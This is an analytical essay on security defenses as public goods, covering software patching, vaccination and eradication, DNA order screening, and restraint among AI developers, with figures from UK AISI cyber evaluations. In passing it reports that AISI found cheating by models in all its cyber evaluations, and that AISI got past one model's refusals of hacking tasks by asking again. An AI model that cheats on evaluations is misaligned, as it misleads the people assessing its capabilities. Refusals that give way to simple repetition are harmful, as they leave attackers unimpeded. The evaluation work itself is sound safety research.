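Murphy and Stone call organizations "trailing-edge" if they rely on old software, employ few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

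Even a firm that patches promptly may miss a system. In March 2017, the credit reporting agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used and patched its systems within days, but overlooked one old web application. Attackers got in through that application 68 days after the flaw became public and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took another 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither.

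Low spending on security may have made sense for many firms while skilled attackers were too scarce to target most of them. Such firms resemble Clara in Varian's model, who has a low ratio of benefit to cost. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheap enough that obscurity no longer protects these firms.

A firm could wait until attacks increase to spend more on security. Murphy and Stone think this is risky because many firms would then be competing for the same scarce security staff, and modernizing old systems takes years. Equifax had spent two years on a modernization plan before its breach and had still not met several of the plan's main objectives. AI could help by keeping an inventory of machines and identifying which need a patch, but each firm would have to adapt the tools to its own systems.

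The case that these firms are slow to defend themselves is stronger than the case that attacks will surge. Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier. This is consistent with the predicted surge, but the figure measures a share of breaches rather than the number of attacks, and it doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

### Whether one unpatched machine endangers the others

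For a single flaw, installing a patch is largely a private good. Much like the inner wall in Brooks's version of Anarchia, the patch protects its owner from attacks on that flaw wherever they come from. So 47 million open instances don't leave everyone defenseless, as they would if installation were a strict weakest link. The WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but machines with the patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier were immune.

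Other people's failures matter to an operator who depends on them or has to trust their machines. *Identifying Tipping Points in a Decision-Theoretic Model of Network Security* (Heimann and Nochenson, 2012) models a local network where protection stops infections from outside but not from unprotected peers. If each of k unprotected peers infects a given user with probability q, a protected user stays clean with probability (1 − q)^k. Protection is a private good when q = 0 and a strict weakest-link good when q = 1, because a single unprotected peer is then certain to infect the user. At q = 0.1, the user's chance of staying clean is 90 percent with one unprotected peer, 59 percent with five and 35 percent with ten.

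In this model, the outcome also depends on who decides whether to install protection. Suppose a network has 20 machines, each worth 10 if it stays clean, and protection costs 8 per machine. An unprotected machine has a 50 percent chance of infection from outside, and q is 0.1. An administrator responsible for all 20 would protect them, because each machine would then yield 2 on average, compared with 0.6 if none were protected. But if every machine had a separate owner, each owner would do better without protection, whatever the others did. Central control of installation can therefore solve an incentive problem as well as save time.

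The aggregation rule depends on how the harm spreads:

| What attackers do | Closest rule for the defense |
|---|---|
| Steal one firm's own secrets | Private good |
| Enter a company through one forgotten machine | Weakest link among its connected machines |
| Steal personal data that several firms hold | Weakest link among those firms |
| Disable a supplier | Weakest link among the suppliers a customer cannot replace |
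| Assemble a botnet from unpatched devices | Summation |
| Compromise a shared cloud service | Single installer, with every customer exposed |

When harm stays local, one firm's protection can divert attackers to its neighbors, as in Sandler's example of two countries. Heimann and Nochenson call this the "weakest target" game and list it among the standard models of network security. Being harder to attack than the neighbors is less reassuring if AI lets attackers go after everyone at once.

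Dependence on suppliers creates many small weakest links rather than one that covers the whole economy. If a company needs ten suppliers and each independently has a 9 percent chance of leaving a dangerous flaw open, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one does, although not every open flaw leads to a breach. An attack can also hurt companies that never deal with the victim. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, drivers rushed to buy gasoline.

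A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that attackers use together, for example to flood a website with traffic. Each additional device makes the botnet somewhat more powerful. If operators patch 91 percent of a million equally useful devices, attackers can still recruit the other 90,000, but they lose most of their capacity.

### Browsers and industrial control systems

Automatic updating does most of the installation work for the operator. A modern browser regularly contacts its maker's server and downloads new versions in the background. It checks a digital signature to confirm the update is genuine, then switches to it when the browser restarts. The user only has to keep the default setting and restart occasionally. Some machines still miss updates because they are switched off, never restarted or too old to run the new version. On other machines, the maker's release date largely determines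 when protection arrives.

Industrial control systems run pumps, turbines and assembly lines. A faulty update could stop production or damage equipment, so engineers test updates first and often wait for a planned shutdown to install them. If a plant shuts down once a year, a patch that arrives at a random time waits six months on average. Using AI to write that patch in an hour instead of a week would barely change when the plant is protected.

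Browsers thus come close to having a single installer for each product, while industrial systems need separate work at each site. A plant's failure is also more likely to harm outsiders if the plant supplies their electricity or water. When no patch is available, the operator can still disconnect the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this for old systems that operators cannot effectively scan, patch or monitor. Disconnecting causes little disruption if the connection was only a convenience, but a lot if the plant depends on remote control.

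### The attackers' pace

AISI measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks the model can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks that leading models can complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

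The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours, so the newest models are close to the top of the scale. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The pre-Mythos doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

The computing budget makes a bigger difference. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) per task. With 50 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the longest task that the best models can reliably complete rises from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which may have inflated some scores.

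AISI's hardest test to date is Zero Energy, a simulated network from December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months preparing the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

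The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The network was small, and its patches dated from before September 2026. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Haigh cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

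AISI nevertheless calls the results a floor, since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. That is reasonable for what the models can do in such a network, but the results don't set a minimum for how often attackers would succeed against a defended one.

Developers can restrict access to these models, but not to models that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models in mid-2026 matched the cyber performance of restricted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI does not claim that downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in restricted models' performance as quickly.

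Four months is nearly three times Verizon's median patching time. If defenders found a flaw with a new restricted model, a typical organization could therefore patch it before a comparable model became freely available. The 9 percent of instances with no near-term prospect of repair would probably stay unpatched.

But attackers may not need a comparable model, because a published patch helps them locate the flaw. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released its patch, so an organization that took 43 days to install it would have finished more than two weeks before the attack. Murphy and Stone report that one of them, using an AI model from 2024, exploited several serious published flaws within hours. The same organization would be exposed to an attacker that fast for almost all of the 43 days.

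Haigh advises organizations to address flaws within hours, not days. Cutting Verizon's median from 43 days to one would require an m of 43. Automatic updates can come close to that speed where a restart is harmless, but a plant that must wait for its annual shutdown needs other protection until then.

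## Disease: vaccines, screening, surveillance and eradication

A vaccine is much like a software patch. One laboratory can design it for everyone, but factories must then make billions of doses and health workers give them to people one at a time. Disease control also relies on defenses with no close parallel in software, such as eradicating a virus or checking orders for synthetic DNA. The table gives the closest aggregation rule for each defense.

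| Defense or stage | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a vaccine | Best shot | One working design can serve every country |
| Making doses | Summation | A dose counts the same whichever factory made it |
| Vaccinating a population | Summation, then threshold | Each dose protects one person, and enough doses can stop the spread |
| Eradicating a disease | Weakest link among countries | The disease can return from any country where it survives |
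| Raising the first alarm | Better shot | The earliest report warns everyone, and later ones confirm it |
| Covering the world with surveillance | Weaker link | A new disease spreads longest where nobody is looking |
| Screening DNA orders | Weakest link or threshold among providers | The rule depends on whether a buyer can tell who screens |
| Protective equipment, germicidal light | Mostly a private good | Most of the benefit goes to the people who use them |

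### When one country will pay for a vaccine

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes the knowledge of how to make a vaccine as a discrete good, since it comes in one lump rather than in small increments. One country may well pay for such a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost.

Suppose three countries value a vaccine at 60, 30 and 10. If the research costs 50, the first country gains by funding it alone. If it costs 80, no country would fund it alone, but all three could gain by sharing the cost. If it costs 120, the research costs more than the vaccine is worth to all three countries combined.

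Barrett thinks the United States was in the first country's position for polio vaccine. No rich country is in that position for tropical diseases that rarely affect its own citizens. He cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10 percent of global research funds went to the 90 percent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Companies also hesitate, because governments find it hard to commit to paying for a vaccine that does not exist yet.

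A best-shot good therefore needs a supplier that is able to provide it and has enough to gain from doing so. AI could help by making research cheaper. In the example, if the cost fell from 80 to 40, the first country would fund the vaccine alone, and no international agreement would be needed. The same cut would not help with a disease that costs every rich country almost nothing.

### COVID-19 vaccines, from genome to coverage

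COVID-19 shows how small a part of the delay can come from the design itself.

| Date | Event | Time since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese researchers publish the genome of the new coronavirus | 0 |
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna settles on the design of its vaccine | 2 days |
| December 2, 2020 | The UK authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 days |
| February 24, 2021 | COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines among countries, makes its first delivery, to Ghana | 410 days |
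| End of 2021 | Fewer than 10 percent of people in low-income countries have had a dose | About 2 years |
| End of 2022 | About 25 percent of people in low-income countries have had a dose | About 3 years |

The British authorization was the first to rest on a completed large trial, although Russia and China had allowed some use of their own vaccines earlier. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, so working ten times faster would have saved less than two days. The design went that quickly only because laboratories had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA. Faster research could have shortened those years, but it could have done much less to shorten the final trials, which had to run until enough volunteers had fallen ill to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

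Poorer countries received their first shipments within a few months of the authorization, but they received too few doses. About three quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021, largely because their governments had ordered early and could pay more. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked every country to vaccinate 70 percent of its people by mid-2022, but low-income countries as a group were still far below that level at the end of the year. Measuring the adoption lag only to the first delivery would give a few months and leave out nearly all of the delay.

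IFP's biosecurity strategy paper *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) calls this rollout the fastest in history. It predicts similar delays for future countermeasures, because national approvals and public attitudes can hold up a vaccine after factories have made it.

COVID-19 vaccination also stayed close to summation. Protection against infection faded and new variants spread among vaccinated people, so no country reached a level of coverage at which the virus died out, but each dose still made its recipient less likely to die.

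### Smallpox and the last countries

Eradication requires every country to stop transmission for good. Let p₁ to pₙ be the share of people immune to a disease in each of n countries. Let p* be the share at which each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so that the disease dies out. If infection rarely crosses borders, eradication requires:

min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ p*

Eradication thus depends on the weakest link among countries, because each country must reach the threshold p*. Suppose p* is 80 percent and three countries have reached 95, 90 and 60 percent. Their average is almost 82 percent, but the disease survives in the third country and can return to the others if their immunity lapses. The average would be enough only if people from all three countries mixed as freely as neighbors do.

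Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, but according to Paxton's *Pox vobiscum*, the United States and its allies objected that they had already invested in eradicating malaria. A decade later the malaria program had failed and the United States had changed its mind. WHO began its intensified smallpox program in 1967. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to CGD, a development research institute. Experts certified eradication in late 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

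The whole process took 184 years, but 171 of them passed before the intensified program began, so most of the lag came before there was a sustained worldwide attempt. The program reached the last endemic case in ten years, and searchers spent more than two further years making sure no cases remained. The 184-year figure also makes adoption look slower than it was, because early vaccine spoiled in the heat. Campaigns in tropical countries depended on freeze-dried vaccine, which manufacturers learned to mass-produce only in the 1950s. Eradication took about 25 years from then.

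Money should not have been an obstacle to eradicating smallpox. The campaign cost $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. According to CGD, international donors contributed $98 million in total, and the countries where the disease was endemic contributed $200 million. CGD calculates that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

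In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett asks why the success of smallpox eradication was so uncertain. In theory, no country should have free ridden, because eradication fails if any country does not eliminate the disease. But some countries could not eliminate it on their own, so success depended on help from others. In theory, the helpers should not have free ridden either, but the campaign struggled to raise money even though Barrett puts the global benefits at more than 400 times the cost.

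Incentives can also weaken as the campaign nears its end. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* quotes an earlier paper by Barrett on this problem. The last country to eliminate a disease eradicates it for the whole world but considers only its own benefit, and its neighbors' success has already reduced its risk of infection. Suppose elimination would cost that country 8, gain it 5 and gain the rest of the world 500. The country would not act alone, although the others could easily afford to pay it enough to make elimination worthwhile.

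This case differs from the laboratory games in which players held back because they distrusted one another. The last country can be certain that everyone else has finished and still lack the money, clinics, motive or peace it needs to finish too. The task force's volume suggests that smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, which WHO had neither the means nor the authority to end.

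Smallpox was also unusually suited to eradication because it had no animal host and left visible marks on its victims. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, it is the only success among seven attempts to eradicate a human disease. Wild polio virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, 37 years after the campaign against it began. Polio eradication also has a second weakest-link problem, because the oral vaccine contains live virus that occasionally regains the ability to cause disease. Any country that kept using it after eradication would endanger those that had stopped vaccinating, so the savings from ending vaccination would depend on every country giving up the oral vaccine.

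### What partial coverage achieves

Health workers can reasonably object that eradication is too strict a standard, because vaccinating half a country saves many lives. The standard epidemic model supports this objection. Suppose each case would infect five others if nobody were immune, and that the vaccine protects completely. The disease then cannot spread once 80 percent of people are vaccinated. The table shows how many people a single outbreak would infect at lower coverage.

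| Share vaccinated | Share of the population infected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 80% | Close to 0% |

Each additional 20 percentage points of coverage prevents a similar number of infections, though the last step prevents somewhat more. For a single outbreak, the rule is therefore closer to summation than to a strict threshold. Crossing the threshold matters mainly because the disease then cannot re-establish itself.

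The history of smallpox fits this pattern. North America and Europe were free of endemic smallpox by 1953, more than two decades before the last case in Somalia. Countries that had eliminated the disease stayed protected while it persisted elsewhere, but they had to keep vaccinating and watching for imported cases. The large American savings came from ending those costs.

Under a threshold rule, therefore, a single laggard does not cancel everyone's efforts. The rule also shortens the wait, as it did for the 100 operators. Up to a fifth of the population could refuse the vaccine without keeping the disease going, as long as they were scattered.

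Unvaccinated people often live near one another, so averages can still mislead under the threshold rule. Suppose half of a country has 95 percent coverage, the other half has 65 percent, and the two halves rarely mix. The national average meets the 80 percent threshold, but an outbreak in the second half would infect about a quarter of its people. Under this rule, delivering a vaccine also still takes far longer than designing one. Low-income countries would have missed even a 50 percent target for COVID-19 vaccination at the end of 2022.

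### Detecting an outbreak

Surveillance can also shorten the wait for a defense by starting the response earlier. One early report can alert every country, and later reports add confirmation and detail, so the first alarm is a better-shot good. But even the best laboratory can recognize a disease only after a sample reaches it.

Suppose a new disease reaches 100 cities in random order, and some of them have laboratories that can recognize it. With one such laboratory, the disease has reached about 50 cities on average by the time the laboratory recognizes it. With 10 laboratories it has reached about 9, with 30 about 3, and with 60 fewer than 2. The first few laboratories therefore provide most of the benefit. But if the laboratories are all in rich countries and the disease starts elsewhere, it may reach many more cities than these averages before a laboratory recognizes it. Once the rich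 countries have good coverage, an additional laboratory helps most in the least monitored region, which makes coverage a weaker-link good.

The people who detect an outbreak must also report it. Barrett describes how the Chinese authorities kept other countries from preparing for SARS, a severe respiratory disease, and let it spread by concealing the outbreak. WHO's International Health Regulations bind every member state that does not explicitly reject them, and they bound China, but at the time they required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Barrett judged the later revision much improved, but noted that a duty to report still does not give countries the capacity to detect outbreaks. A country without laboratories can comply with the rules and still report nothing because it has not detected the outbreak.

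### Masks, air filters and germicidal light

Protective equipment depends much less on other people's cooperation. A good respirator protects its wearer even when no one else in the room has one, and a lamp that kills airborne microbes protects the people in the room. The benefits of such defenses go mostly to their users, who therefore have a reason to pay for them whatever their neighbors do.

Protective equipment also somewhat benefits people who don't use it, because users who avoid infection don't pass it on. Suppose each case infects two others, and equipment prevents 80 percent of its users' infections. If half of the population uses it, each case infects 1.2 others. The outbreak starts to shrink only once more than 62.5 percent use it, but users gain some protection even if the population never reaches that threshold.

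These defenses can also arrive earlier than vaccines. A vaccine designer usually has to know the pathogen first, but an office can install filters and lamps years before anyone identifies the next pathogen. The exposure window can therefore be negative, but only for people who install the equipment before an outbreak.

### Who screens orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial providers. Providers that screen orders compare each one with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Screening can delay an attack, which gives researchers and health services more time to prepare.

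Concern about AI has made this more urgent. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence on whether models help novices is mixed. IFP describes a randomized trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but participants with access to them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The trial is not a guide to how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help.

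Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* lists 36 current member companies, with about 80 percent of the global market. Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, counts 40 members from 10 countries.

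The consortium's 80 percent share is measured by sales. IFP estimates that about 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and the consortium's members make up no more than about a fifth of them. The share of providers that screen may be higher, since companies can screen without joining. Market share measures how much ordinary trade passes through screening, but the number of providers matters more against a malicious buyer, who could go to any seller.

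Estimates of each country's share of DNA synthesis providers also vary by source. IFP places 33 percent of gene-length providers in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, which counts all companies that make custom DNA or RNA, finds 111 in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India. A government that claims to have covered "most providers" should say which list it used.

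Providers that do not screen are in Clara's position, since they would pay for the checks while almost all the benefit would go to other people. IFP cites studies of a British mandate in which the estimated gain to society was £3.50 for every £1 spent. AI is lowering the cost of screening. In one study, checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI assistance and $14.04 with a human reviewer, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210, so the cost of an AI-assisted check is small by comparison.

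### Rules in the United States, the EU and the UK

The US government first tried to promote screening through its funding. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required agencies to make their grant recipients buy synthetic nucleic acids only from providers that screen. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, the requirement was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

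The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the lab), from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years.

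The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost three and a half years after the first framework. The delay could grow because NIST's work depends on available funding.

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, with phased introduction until October 2027 | Federally funded life-science researchers and the suppliers that want to sell to them |
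| EU | Screening is part of the proposed Biotech Act | Nobody yet under EU-wide screening rules |
| UK | Government has named mandatory screening a priority | Nobody yet under a general screening mandate |

The EU proposal has moved slowly. Ministers agreed on one part of the package in June, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but Austrian legislators were still debating the Commission's proposal on October 7 (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026). The UK has a stated priority but no mandate, according to IFP.

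The American rule may still influence foreign sellers that the US does not regulate. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) argues that access to the US market could spread screening through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. IFP knows of a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

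This influence is weakest where the gap in screening is largest. NTI points out that a company with only privately funded customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening, and Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many providers in low- and middle-income countries have no explicit mandate to screen. A bill before the US Senate, described in AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, would cover every provider that sells to American customers, but not companies that sell only elsewhere.

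### Whether one careless provider defeats the rest

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* takes the weakest-link view that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. IFP disagrees, arguing that screening also deters people from ordering and helps the police find those who try, if buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen. In its model, risk falls little until about 50 to 60 percent of suppliers screen, then falls quickly, so IFP aims for more than 80 percent by 2030.

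In a simpler model, a malicious buyer's chance of eventually succeeding depends heavily on what the buyer knows. Suppose screening stops 90 percent of dangerous orders, and half of the buyers it stops are arrested or give up, while the rest try again. The table gives the resulting chances.

| Share of providers that screen | Buyer cannot tell who screens | Buyer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
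| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

If buyers can tell which providers do not screen, screening is a strict weakest link, and nothing improves until the last provider joins. If they cannot, each increase in coverage helps, with later increases helping more than early ones. This simple version has no sudden threshold. IFP's model also includes deterrence and the chance of identifying a provider that does not screen, so its steeper curve depends on estimates of how malicious buyers behave. IFP says nothing special happens at exactly 80 percent.

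Reporting suspicious orders matters as well as refusing them. If every blocked attempt ended in arrest or surrender, the success rate at 80 percent coverage would fall from 44 to 28 percent. The new American reporting requirement could therefore add protection even where it does not extend coverage to new providers.

IFP supports its case with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where LoJack was introduced, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison supports the idea that uncertainty deters criminals, but it is too favorable to screening. If 2 percent of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64 percent chance of taking at least one that does. Someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once, and a 2 percent risk would hardly deter them. Screening therefore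 needs far higher coverage than LoJack did.

Improving the software is easier than reaching that coverage. IFP reports that developers updated the screening tools after a 2025 paper in *Science* on strengthening screening against AI-designed proteins. Providers that use those tools can benefit from the fix without repeating the research, but the update does nothing for a provider that does not screen. IFP doesn't say how many providers run the improved versions, so the episode is evidence that the tools were fixed quickly, but not that protection is widespread. It also supports IFP's view that bringing in more providers should come before most technical improvements.

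Even wide screening coverage may not last. IFP's paper was written by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, and they have an interest in screening's success. Yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), also writing for Sentinel Bio, accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University on the new American policy. Gronvall regards screening as necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

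The two positions are compatible if screening is valuable because it delays attacks. Each year of delay shortens the exposure window by a year, but the length of the remaining window still depends on how quickly people deploy the other defenses.

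## AI developers: shared restraint and protective AI

AI developers can protect people by holding back a dangerous model until it has safeguards, much as a DNA company does by refusing a suspicious order. "AI safety" can mean this restraint, but people also use it to mean research into making models safe and the daily work of applying that research. These three goods follow different aggregation rules and protect people at different times.

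| Good | Closest rule | Protection begins | Protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | Best shot | When the first discoverer shares it | When it no longer works on newer models |
| Application of that knowledge | Weakest link | When the last developer applies it | When any developer stops |
| Restraint | Weakest link | At once | With the first defection |

### Safety knowledge and its application

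If one research group works out how to make a model safer, every other developer can copy the method. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives the example of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets its specification. The paper suggests concentrating resources on a few such problems, as the best-shot rule implies.

But the discoverer may have good reason to keep the method secret. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes models safer also makes them more powerful. For example, a better way of seeing how a model reaches its answers could help its developer catch dangerous behavior, but also help a rival build a stronger model. The paradox affects research on making models more reliable and on making them pursue the goals their developers intend. It matters much less for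 testing procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, which developers can share without revealing much to rivals.

Each developer needs staff, computing power and time to apply the knowledge, so Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to free ride. They treat basic safety measures as a weakest-link good among all jurisdictions where people develop or deploy AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger the rest.

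The weakest-link rule fits AI failures that spread, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen. It doesn't fit many other kinds of failure. A model that gives bad tax advice, for example, harms the people who rely on it but leaves other developers' customers no worse off. For failures that spread, the relevant parties are the developers whose models are capable enough to do such harm, a much shorter list than all the companies that use AI. Blomquist and colleagues themselves worry that calling safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of these few leading developers.

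A government might supply some of this good alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do. A powerful state could set and enforce safety standards for its own benefit, which would also make other countries safer. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that uncoordinated action may lead rivals to race harder.

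### Restraint ends with the first defection

If the islanders of Anarchia had finished their dikes, each might be tempted to dig sand out of her own stretch and sell it. The island would be safe from the first day of an agreement not to dig, and would stop being safe as soon as one islander broke it. With d₁ to dₙ as the dates on which n developers stop holding back, protection ends at:

T = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

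Unlike a weakest-link defense that parties must install, shared restraint has no adoption lag, but it lasts only until the first developer abandons it.

If each of n developers independently has a 10 percent chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that none defects that year is 0.9ⁿ.

| Developers | All hold for one year | All hold for three years | Time until a defection is as likely as not |
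|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 6.6 years |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 4 months |

If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of defecting in a given year, twenty developers would each have to cut that chance to 2.6 percent to be as likely to get through the year without a defection.

Developers' decisions to defect are unlikely to be fully independent of each other. If all twenty would defect for the same reason on the same day, the chance that they all keep to the restraint for a year is 0.90, the same as for one developer. The table assumes independence, so it is more accurate when developers answer to different governments and investors than when one law binds them all.

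The number of developers who could defect also grows as others catch up with the leader. Suppose only one can build a dangerous model for the first six months, five can for the next six, and twenty can after that. The chance that nobody defects within 18 months is 25 percent. If each stage lasted a year instead, the chance over the same 18 months would be 69 percent. A longer head start for the leader can therefore lower the risk substantially, even if no developer becomes more trustworthy.

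### How soon others catch up

The best-measured head start is that of closed models, which people can use only through the developer, over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used its index of general capability to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months.

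General capability is only a rough guide to danger. The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found for hacking comes from two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks that test skills such as finding software flaws and working out how a program functions without its source code. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

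Later estimates vary just as much. In October 2026, Barry applied a cyber-only version of Epoch's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
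| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days for the closest open-weight model |

These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and suggests that the lag is almost twice what public tests show. Epoch's four-month figure would then be closer to eight months. However, open-weight models may do worse on private tests partly because outside companies host them poorly.

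An average lag can also hide a sudden jump at the frontier. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become downloadable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The strongest models gained the most serious kind of control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, at least against a small, unmonitored network.

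The lag is a better guide to how long safeguards matter than to how long a pause in development would last. A closed rival may be only weeks behind the leader and could overtake it during a pause long before any open-weight model did. But followers may catch up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the leader's outputs. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that in late July the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies had done this improperly. If distillation explains much of the followers' speed, a leader that kept a model entirely to itself would stay ahead for longer than these estimates imply.

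Releasing a dangerous model's weights is also an irreversible defection. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, which got further.

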